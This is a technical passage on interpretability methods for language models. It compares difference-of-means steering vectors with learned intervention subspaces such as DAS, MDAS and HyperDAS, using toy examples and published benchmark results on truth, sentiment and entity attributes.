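DAS can do better on skewed data because the counterfactual labels contain information that the averages lack. Suppose *C* always equals *Z*, so the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Then **d** = (2, 2), and swapping along it copies the source entirely. The counterfactual label for the base (1, 1) and the source (−1, −1) is still "*Z* negative, *C* positive", and only a direction near the first axis produces that. This works only if the network's output reveals *C*. If the output depends on *Z* alone, any direction between −22.5 and 67.5 degrees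 satisfies the labels, including **d**, so the labels do not favor the first axis.

A researcher who uses averaging has to remove the correlation from the data. Matched pairs that differ only in *Z* all have the difference (2, 0). Taking the difference of means separately within each value of *C* gives the same vector. If we know the direction of *C*, we can also subtract the component due to *C* afterwards: (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0). All of these remedies require knowing about *C*, and texts can differ in topic, style or length in ways nobody has labelled.

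Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such a confound harms steering. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a collection of steering tasks, and built two equally large training sets for each. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic group. Their vector was the concept's mean minus the average of all class means, a close relative of **d**. A judge model rated the steered text for concept, relevance and fluency, and the combined score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. The vector from the skewed set was mostly a topic vector, with a cosine of 0.849 to the topic direction.

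Subtracting the known topic direction restored the score to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues also proposed a filter that needs no topic labels. It keeps only the part of the vector along directions where the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other classes, and it reached 0.543. The test somewhat favours their method because they planted the kind of nuisance it removes, but this does not affect the drop in score without any correction.

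### Three values at the corners of a triangle

A difference of means compares two groups, but some variables have more than two values. Place three equally common values at

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The difference A − B works perfectly for swaps between A and B. With B as the base and C as the source, however, the swap produces (0.25, 0.43). This point is midway between A and B, and it is further from C, the value we wanted to transfer, than from either of them. Subtracting the average of B and C from A instead gives the direction (1.5, 0). B and C have the same coordinate along this direction, so swapping one into the other changes nothing.

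No other single direction transfers every value either. A swap brings the activation closer to the source than to the base only if the swapped direction lies within 45 degrees of the line joining them. The three sides of the triangle are 60 degrees apart, so no direction lies within 45 degrees of all three. A DAS subspace with *k* = 1 is a single direction, so it fails too. Swapping the whole plane transfers every value.

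Averages can also find this plane, because the differences A − B and A − C span it. In general, a variable with *k* values needs up to *k* − 1 differences. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves a related result. Preventing every linear classifier from predicting a variable with several values requires removing the whole space that its class means span around the overall mean. The limitation in the triangle comes from using one vector rather than from averaging. This limitation matters for variables that models place on a circle, like the day of the week.

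### A variable whose averages coincide

Let **h** = (*h*₁, *h*₂), where each entry is 1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, and let *Z* = *h*₁*h*₂. The activations with *Z* = 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with *Z* = −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means **d** is (0, 0) and gives no direction to add, project out or swap along.

Changing *Z* from −1 to 1 moves the activation by (2, 0) when *h*₂ = 1 and by (−2, 0) when *h*₂ = −1, and the two shifts cancel. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of steering in a particle-physics model, describes the general problem that a difference of means optimises only the average response, so large individual responses can cancel. In trained language models the cancellation is usually less complete. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and found that the best steering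 direction for each cluster differed substantially from the single global one.

A linear classifier would not help here either. *LEACE* proves that if the class means coincide, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, and that the converse also holds. This is because a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every activation with its class mean, and if the means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every class.

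Swapping the whole plane transfers *Z*, because the base receives both entries from the source and a later layer that multiplies them produces the source's product. Swapping *h*₁ alone gives the right product only when the base and source have the same *h*₂. DAS with *k* = 2 would therefore find the plane and reach a perfect IIA. But the network may not compute *Z* until a later layer, as with the word relation in BERT.

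Information about *Z* can also survive an intervention that makes the class means equal. In the earlier example with **h** = (*Z*, *C*) and **d** = (2, 1), projecting out **d** leaves a single coordinate proportional to *Z* − 2*C*. When *Z* = 1, *Z* − 2*C* is −1 on three quarters of inputs and 3 on the rest. When *Z* = −1, it is 1 on three quarters and −3 on the rest. Both averages are zero, so no linear classifier beats a constant guess. But the coordinate has a different value for each of the four combinations of *Z* and *C*, so a non-linear classifier could recover *Z* every time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erased representations with non-linear classifiers too. If projecting out **d** doesn't change a network's behaviour, the network may still use *Z*.

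### A base that already has the target value

Steering overshoots here too, as it did in the two-neuron network when *p* was already true. With balanced data, **d** = (2, 0), so adding **d** takes (1, 1) to (3, 1), while swapping in *Z* from a source with *Z* = 1 leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

One remedy is to add **d** only where the variable has the old value. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) defines steering with this restriction, as an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) applied only to inputs with the old value. Among the maps that make the two class means equal, adding the difference of means changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Restricting the edit this way requires knowing the variable's current value for each input.

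*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) avoids that requirement by setting the coordinate along **d** instead of adding to it. The method removes the activation's component along **d**, inserts the component of the group mean for the old value, and then adds α**d**. For the activation (1, 1), with α = 1, this gives

(1, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) + (2, 0) = (1, 1)

Setting α = 0 gives (−1, 1), which is much closer to the result of a swap. But this method assigns every input the group average, while a swap copies the coordinate of one source. If activations with *Z* = 1 had first coordinates between 0.7 and 1.3, a swap would preserve that variation. This is useful if the coordinate represents a degree, such as how favourable a review is, and harmful if it represents something else.

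### The case for averaging

Averaging takes little compute and has a unique answer that does not depend on a learning rate or a starting point. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes its vectors from only 50 positive and 50 negative samples. The average is calculated without using the network's output, so it cannot select a direction merely because moving along it has a strong effect. An optimiser could select such a direction even if the network hardly uses it on normal inputs.

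There are also mathematical reasons to choose **d**. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the fixed vector **u** that best turns the negative activation of each pair, **h**₋, into its positive counterpart, **h**₊. They measure the error by the average of ‖**h**₊ − **h**₋ − **u**‖². The mean minimises squared error, so the best **u** is mean(**h**₊ − **h**₋), which is **d**, for any distribution of pairs with finite means. However, this error measures distance between activations, and two activations can be close together and still differ in the direction that later layers use.

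Im and Li also compared steering directions on a 2023 Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, across seven behaviours including refusal and wealth seeking. The model gave the desired multiple-choice answer 75 per cent of the time on average when steered with **d**, and 57 per cent when steered with a classifier's direction. Xenos and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 and found that plain mean differences scored lower than their filtered version in all twelve settings.

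### Belrose's worst-case argument

A stronger argument for **d** applies when a researcher does not know exactly what the network reads. The labels for *Z* might be noisy, or the network might use a related concept, such as "widely believed" instead of "true". Nora Belrose set out the argument in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, an AI research group, where she considered which edit is safe despite this uncertainty.

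She assumes that the network's concept corresponds to a linear score η(**h**) = **β**·**h** + α, where **β** is unknown. The score only has to predict the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. The loss that measures the prediction must be convex and must fall when the score moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy meets both conditions.

It follows that **β**·**d** > 0. Suppose instead that **β**·**d** ≤ 0, so the average score for *Z* = 1 is no higher than the average for *Z* = 0. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, since this moves each class's score towards its correct label or leaves it unchanged. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the original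 score does better than any constant guess.

Adding a unit vector **u** changes the score by **β**·**u**. The vector **β** is a positive multiple of **d** plus a vector orthogonal to **d**, which the assumptions leave unrestricted. If **u** has any component orthogonal to **d**, some permitted **β** makes the change as negative as we like. If **u** points in the direction of **d**, the change is positive for every permitted **β**, so this direction maximises the worst-case effect.

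We can see the trade-off by comparing a step of length 1 along the first axis with one of the same length along **d** = (2, 1), the vector from the correlated data.

| What the network reads | **β** | Step along the first axis | Step along **d** |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Mostly *C* | (−0.4, 1) | −0.40 | 0.09 |

Both scores are permitted because any score with a positive **β**·**d** beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling, and **β**·**d** is 2 for the first score and 0.2 for the second. The theorem guarantees that a step along **d** changes the score in the right direction, but it sets no minimum on the size of the change.

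The table also shows why this guarantee does not settle the choice between **d** and a learned subspace. The first axis is correct if we want to change *Z* and keep *C*. The theorem supports **d** because the network might actually use *C*, and the component of **d** along *C* covers that case. In an interchange intervention, the same component is an error. The theorem also covers only binary variables, linear scores and additive edits. It does not apply when the class means coincide, because then no linear score beats a constant guess.

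Once **β** is known, a step along **β** has the largest effect. DAS measures how the output responds to swaps, which provides information about what later layers use. A follow-up post from EleutherAI extends the result for **d** from adding vectors to erasing binary concepts.

### Truth directions and logistic regression

The best-known experiment in favour of **d** compares it with the direction of a linear classifier. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded a language model's activations at the end of simple statements such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". They computed **d** as the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, and fitted the classifier by logistic regression.

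They then tested both directions on a different topic. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish vocabulary with the labels "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by a third statement for the model to label. Adding a direction should make a false statement look true, and subtracting it should make a true statement look false. The score is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the model labels the altered statements as confidently as real statements of the opposite kind. The table gives the scores for two LLaMA-2 models from 2023, with logistic regression first and the mean difference second in each cell.

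| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
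| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction had a much stronger effect than the logistic regression direction in every comparison, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, and logistic regression was better at making the model treat true statements as false for both sets of city statements.

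Marks and Tegmark explain the gap by supposing that the direction for truth partly overlaps with that of another feature. For example, suppose **h** = *Z*(1, 0) + *C*(1, 1), where *Z* and *C* are independent and each is ±1. The activations are (2, 1) and (0, −1) for *Z* = 1, and (0, 1) and (−2, −1) for *Z* = −1. The mean difference is (2, 0), which is exactly the change in **h** when *Z* goes from −1 to 1. Logistic regression instead tends towards (1, −1), which ignores *C* because *h*₁ − *h*₂ = *Z*. So (1, −1) is better for reading *Z* and (2, 0) for changing it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also distinguishes the direction in which a feature moves activations from the direction perpendicular to the best decision boundary.

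An orthogonal swap fails here because it reads and writes along the same direction. Take the base (0, 1), with *Z* = −1 and *C* = 1, and the source (0, −1), with *Z* = 1 and *C* = −1. Swapping along (1, 0) changes nothing, since the first coordinate is 0 in both. Swapping along (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which sets *Z* to 1 but moves *C* halfway to the source's value. Adding (2, 0) to the base gives (2, 1), which sets *Z* to 1 and leaves *C* at 1.

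The length of the added vector may account for part of the measured gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moved its classifier's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For logistic regression, the resulting vector is the projection of **d** onto the classifier's direction, so it cannot be longer than **d**. In the numerical example it is (1, −1), with length 1.41, while **d** has length 2. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fixed step size produced effects of very different magnitude across classifiers, and uses a step size chosen separately for each classifier, model, dataset and layer.

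A strong effect does not establish that a direction represents truth, as the last row of the table shows. The training data for that row was text with a probable or an improbable last word, and it contained no true or false statements. Its mean difference still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the smaller model. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so a direction for probable text could be mistaken for a direction for truth. Adding negated city statements to the training data counters this confound, and it raised the scores of the mean difference on both models. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the scores sharply on the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

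Later work has shown more clearly that interventions along mean-difference directions have an effect than that they work better than the alternatives. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the mean-difference experiment with cities and negations on the 13-billion-parameter model and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97, but they did not repeat the interventions with logistic regression. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that steering along mean-difference truth vectors switched the label in almost all cases, except on Qwen, where it did so reliably for only one kind of dataset.

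Being able to read truth from the activations does not guarantee that steering will work. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier recovered a statement's truth perfectly, but adding the classifier's direction to the activations in steps of up to 8.6 per cent of the typical activation's length had no consistent effect. One of these tests could have detected only an increase in truthful answers, because their rate started at zero.

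A single truth direction has also become less plausible. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B (2024). They chose logistic regression after comparing it with mean differences for detecting falsehoods. Some directions they found separated true from false in every domain, while others worked in only one. Steering along the domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Averaging over more kinds of statement might therefore give a better detector but a weaker steering vector, although Ying and colleagues extracted these directions with classifiers and did not test this for mean differences.

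## Changing one variable while leaving the others alone

A swap that gives the base the source's value of one variable may also change other variables. A subspace isolates a variable if changing the subspace's contents leaves the other variables unchanged.

An intervention can have a high transfer rate without isolating the target variable, because swapping an entire activation transfers everything else it encodes too. If we replace a language model's activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo", the model may place Paris in Japan, but it will probably also place Paris in Asia and give Japanese as its language. If we test only the country, this swap scores as well as one that changes nothing else.

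### How the training pairs decide what is isolated

DAS learns to leave another variable unchanged only if swapping that variable would raise the loss on some of its training pairs. Let **h** = (*Z*, *C*, *D*), where each variable is 1 or −1, and suppose we look for *Z* with a two-dimensional subspace. The base **b** = (1, 1, 1) and the source **s** = (−1, 1, 1) differ only in *Z*. The swap gives **b** + π(**s** − **b**), where π projects onto the subspace, and **s** − **b** = (−2, 0, 0) lies along the first axis. Every subspace that contains this axis therefore produces (−1, 1, 1) and has the same loss on this pair, whether its second dimension carries *C*, *D* or a mixture. Swapping all three coordinates also gives this loss.

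If the source is (−1, −1, 1), *C* differs as well. Swapping in the source's first two coordinates gives (−1, −1, 1), which changes *C*, while swapping in its first and third gives (−1, 1, 1), which keeps *C* the same. Training for isolation therefore requires pairs in which the other variable differs and the correct output depends on it. The counterfactual label for such a pair is the base's answer.

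Matched pairs remove confounds from a difference of means, but in DAS they can hide a failure to isolate the variable. The problem is smaller when *k* = 1, because in this example only the first axis transfers the whole difference. Larger subspaces can also contain variables that the matched pairs don't test.

Muratore and Mathis build the requirement into their training targets. Let *q*(*b*) and *q*(*s*) be the unaltered model's probabilities for the possible answers on the base and the source. The target after the swap is

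τ = γ*q*(*s*) + (1 − γ)*q*(*b*)

where γ is 1 if the base question concerns the target variable and 0 otherwise. If we swap the continent, a question about the continent should get the source's answer, and a question about the language should keep the base's. Muratore and Mathis pair bases and sources at random within groups of comparable prompts. They also read the targets from the model itself, so they need no list of correct answers.

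### RAVEL: entities with several attributes

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests transfer and isolation together. It covers five entity types, and every entity has all the attributes of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
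| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Each test has a target attribute, a base question about one entity and a source text that mentions another. For example, the target is the continent and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". If the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the correct output after the swap is "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the correct output is still "French". Two scores measure these outcomes for a target attribute *A*:

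Cause(*A*) = share of swaps after which a question about *A* gets the source's value

Iso(*A*) = share of swaps after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

The combined score, Disentangle, is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100, so its Disentangle score is about 50. An intervention that transfers every attribute also scores about 50. We therefore need to look at both components when a Disentangle score is near 50.

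Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 2 7B (2023). They kept entities and prompts on which the model was usually right, with an average accuracy of 94 to 97 per cent, and intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. One version of the test used entities absent from the training data, and the other used new prompts about familiar entities.

### MDAS: a loss for side effects

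Huang and colleagues' ordinary DAS trains only on questions about the target attribute, so its loss takes no account of the Iso score. They therefore proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for the other attributes. For an entity type with *n* attributes, the loss is

*L* = *L*_Cause(*A*) + (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *L*_Iso(*A*\*)

where the sum runs over every attribute *A*\* other than *A*. Each term is a cross-entropy loss. *L*_Cause is small when the model gives the source's value of *A*, and *L*_Iso(*A*\*) is small when it still gives the base's value of *A*\*.

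The additional term can change which of two subspaces we choose. Suppose country and language are the only attributes, and we swap the country from Tokyo into Paris.

| Subspace | P("Japan") | P("French") | DAS loss | MDAS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

DAS favors the first subspace because it transfers the country more reliably, while MDAS favors the second because it leaves the language unchanged, even though it transfers the country somewhat less reliably.

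Huang and colleagues compared both methods with several alternatives, including a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that represents an activation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They did not test a difference of means. The table gives the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
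|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | everything at the chosen token | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | directions of high variance, selected by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | features selected by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear classifier | the subspace whose removal most impairs a classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | neurons selected by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
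| Multi-task neuron mask | the same, with the additional loss | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | a subspace learned from swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | the same, with the additional loss | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS did best in both tests, but several of the other methods scored no better than leaving the activation unchanged, and swapping the whole activation did worse than that. The same swap counts towards both of its scores, which total about 81, so roughly a fifth of the outputs matched neither entity. One likely reason is that the other tokens of the name still carried information about the base.

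The sparse autoencoder's score depends on how its features were selected as well as on the features themselves. Huang and colleagues selected them with a classifier, while DAS chose its subspace by its effect on the output. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the Cause and Iso scores but trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, which is closer to how DAS chooses its subspace.

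### What MDAS gains and loses

The scores for cities show where the improvement comes from. These are for cities absent from the training data.

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
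| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

DAS transferred the country in 84 per cent of cases but left the other attributes intact in only 30 per cent. The additional loss raised the Iso score of every attribute, by about 38 points on average, and lowered every Cause score, by about 16 points on average.

On verbs, MDAS lost nearly all transfer. For the past tense of new verbs, DAS had a Cause score of 92.0 and an Iso score of 11.9, whereas MDAS had 1.2 and 88.4. Verbs are an extreme case because the past tense almost identifies the verb, and the verb determines everything else. To score well on both, a method would have to make the model give "ate" as the past tense of "walk" while still giving "walks" as its singular form.

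*Bucketing the Good Apples* later found a similar problem with an MDAS subspace for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3 per cent. The study then grouped cities so that swaps within a group nearly always gave the right output. One group consisted mainly of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98 per cent within each. The study concluded that MDAS had isolated language by collapsing its representation into a few coarse clusters. But when two cities share a language, the correct output is the base's own answer, so even a subspace with no information about language would give the right output. The high scores within the groups are therefore weak evidence that the subspace represents language at all.

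### Attributes that stay entangled

Some attributes of cities remained hard to separate. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS to find a subspace for a city's country, intervening on that subspace also changed the language, and vice versa. The same happened with latitude and longitude. MDAS reduced these side effects and could separate language from continent, but it could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

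The five methods that learned from attribute or counterfactual labels all had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. This suggests that the cause lies partly in the model, but it is not conclusive because every method intervened at the same token and trained on the same data. MDAS's Iso score for the country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a pair that looks inseparable at one layer may be separable at a later one.

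Entanglement can also mean that the hypothesised algorithm is wrong. RAVEL treats the attributes as parallel variables, so changing a city's country should leave its language alone. But if the model derives the language from the country, moving Paris to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. The Iso score would count that change as a failure, even though the swap had isolated the country correctly. Huang and colleagues recognise that changing one attribute may unavoidably affect another, but the score alone does not distinguish such effects from those of a badly chosen subspace.

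The form of the answers can also make one variable depend on another. Many time zone names, such as "Europe/Moscow" and "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. With DAS, swapping the continent changed the time zone in 62 per cent of cases.

Learned subspaces still separate attributes better than a whole-activation swap in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B (2024). When *MIB* targeted the country, swapping the whole vector gave an IIA of around 50 per cent or lower at every layer. DAS reached high accuracy in the middle layers when the source text was a question about an attribute.

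### HyperDAS: predicting where to intervene

In MDAS, the researcher chooses the token. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose both the tokens and the subspace. The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city" and has access to the target model's activations on the base and the source. It pairs tokens in the source with tokens in the base and produces a vector **v** that determines the subspace.

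The vector does this by reflecting a learned set of directions through the matrix

*I* − 2**vv**ᵀ/(**v**ᵀ**v**)

For **v** = (1, 1), the reflection sends the direction (1, 0) to (0, −1). A reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the reflected directions are always valid for a subspace swap. HyperDAS can therefore use a different subspace for each description and pair of inputs, whereas MDAS learns one fixed subspace per attribute.

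Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B (2024) with a separate hypernetwork for each entity type. They also trained a symmetric variant, which must choose positions the same way for the base and the source. Each cell shows the Cause score followed by the Iso score.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
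| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle score | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, HyperDAS had the highest average score but used about 2.4 times as much training compute as MDAS. It improved both transfer and isolation for cities, but only isolation for laureates and occupations.

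Sun and colleagues worry that a learner this powerful may insert new information into the model instead of finding existing information. They observed one such shortcut in training. Suppose the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the target attribute is the latitude. The correct output is still "Austria", so a hypernetwork that can detect that the question concerns the country can get the right answer by not intervening, without learning any subspace for latitude. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that reveals which attribute the question is about.

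Sun and colleagues found a second problem in how the hypernetwork selects tokens. During training it can mix activations from several tokens, using gradual weights like those in Boundless DAS. Without a suitable penalty, it learned mixtures that scored well in training but failed when the test required one-to-one pairs of tokens. They regard such mixtures as closer to steering or editing than to interpretation, and added a loss that discourages them.

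These restrictions block the shortcuts that Sun and colleagues found, but others may remain. For city names with three tokens, standard HyperDAS usually read from the last token of the source's name but wrote to the second-last token of the base's, although we would expect to read and change an attribute in the same place if a token stores it. The symmetric variant used the last token for both. Its average score is barely higher than that of MDAS, mainly because its Cause score for verbs is so low, but it scores clearly higher than MDAS on cities. The standard version's near-perfect verb result therefore depends on being able to treat the two inputs differently. The test prompts were new, but the verbs had all appeared in training, so that result may partly reflect learned edits for particular verbs.

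### Two variables from two sources

RAVEL changes one attribute at a time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* takes one variable from each of two sources and inserts both into one base. Its questions have the form "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The first variable is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, and the second is the difference between the logarithms of the two unit sizes. If their sum is positive, the first quantity is larger. The table gives three examples, using base-10 logarithms.

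| Input | Quantities | Number difference | Unit difference | Sum | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 110 cm, 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | second |
| Source for the number | 50 cm, 5 m | 1 | −2 | −1 | second |
| Source for the unit | 3 cm, 300 mm | −2 | 1 | −1 | second |
| Base after both swaps | | 1 | 1 | 2 | first |

The answer to all three questions is the second quantity, but the counterfactual label is the first, so copying the answer from either source would give the wrong result. To produce the label, the number subspace must also leave out its source's unit difference, and the unit subspace must leave out its source's number difference.

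The study trained DAS on 20,000 such combinations, with 512 dimensions per variable, and tested it on another 1,000. Half of the swaps should change the output, so chance is 0.5. In Qwen3-4B-Base (2025), the number and unit differences had a higher IIA than three alternatives at every reported layer. The first alternative used the full sizes of the two quantities, the second used the two numbers and two units as four separate variables, and the third combined the number difference with the two separate units. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, and the ranking was similar in other Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models.

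This is evidence that the two variables can be set separately, but the test does not measure other side effects. Once both variables have been replaced, the label depends only on the sources, so the swap can succeed without preserving any variable from the base.

The swaps also do not show that the model uses heuristics, because a model that followed the exact rule for comparing quantities, which is to add the two differences, would pass too. The evidence for heuristics comes from a separate regression that predicted how strongly the model preferred one answer. When the two quantities were nearly equal, the exact sum explained only 2 per cent of the variance, while the signs of the two differences explained 76 per cent. The learned subspaces could therefore carry little more than which number and which unit is larger, and many swaps would still give the right label.

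## Experiments that compare learned subspaces with mean differences

Researchers have compared learned directions with difference-of-means directions in two settings. In the first, they swap the coordinate along each direction and measure how far the output moves towards the source's value. In the second, they add a vector to the activations while the model writes free text, and rate the text. The two settings test different properties of a direction, so the method that does better in one can do worse in the other.

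### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for a direction that distinguishes positive from negative sentiment. They used prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which call for a word like "great", and matching prompts with negative words, which call for a word like "terrible". From the residual vectors at the adjective they derived five directions:

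- the mean difference
- the weights of a logistic regression classifier
- a one-dimensional DAS subspace
- the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most
- the line between two clusters that the k-means algorithm found without labels

Only DAS used the model's output, because its training raised the score of the source's answer words relative to the base's.

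In the first layer of GPT-2 small (2019), the five directions were close together. The mean difference had a cosine of 0.99 with logistic regression and 0.87 with DAS, while a random direction had a cosine below 0.03 with all of them. Tigges and colleagues inferred that the methods all approximate one sentiment direction, with some noise. But a cosine of 0.87 is an angle of 30 degrees, and about a quarter of the DAS direction's squared length is orthogonal to the mean difference. We cannot determine from the cosine alone whether that part is noise or something that later layers use.

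The swap results suggest that differences of this size can matter, although they come from another model, Pythia 1.4B (2023). The table shows how much the model's preference between the two answers changed, as a percentage of the gap between base and source. It also shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer flipped. The simple prompts contained adjectives that had not appeared in training. The reviews are phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews with human ratings.

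| Direction | Simple prompts: change | Simple prompts: flipped | Reviews: change | Reviews: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
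| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

DAS was trained on the quantity in the first column, so its lead there is unsurprising. Its lead on the reviews is more informative because both the phrases and the answer words were new, with the model now choosing between "Positive" and "Negative". DAS flipped three times as many of these answers as the mean difference did. Adding a second and third dimension did not help on the simple prompts and reduced the effect on the reviews, so the extra dimensions probably fitted details of the training adjectives.

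Logistic regression did better at reading sentiment. Tigges and colleagues, again using GPT-2 small, took the words with the most extreme coordinates in ordinary web text and asked GPT-4 to label them as positive, neutral or negative. The labels agreed with the logistic regression direction for 89 per cent of the words, with DAS for 86 per cent and with the mean difference for 80 per cent. They also tested 27 phrases in which a negation reverses a word's sentiment, such as "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the coordinate changed sign in all of the phrases along the logistic regression direction, in 96 per cent along the DAS direction and in 89 per cent along the mean difference.

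*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) still uses the difference between the means of positive and negative texts as its reference direction for sentiment, and measures the cosine between that direction and one derived from emotion words.

### CausalGym and its control tasks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods for finding a single direction to swap, including DAS, a linear classifier and the mean difference. They used 29 grammatical tasks and the Pythia models (2023), from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of sentence pairs that differ in one feature, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which take "is" and "are". For every task, layer and position in the sentence, they derived directions from 400 examples and tested the swaps on 100 others.

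They measured the effect of a swap with a log odds-ratio:

log [ P(base's word) / P(source's word) before the swap × P(source's word) / P(base's word) after it ]

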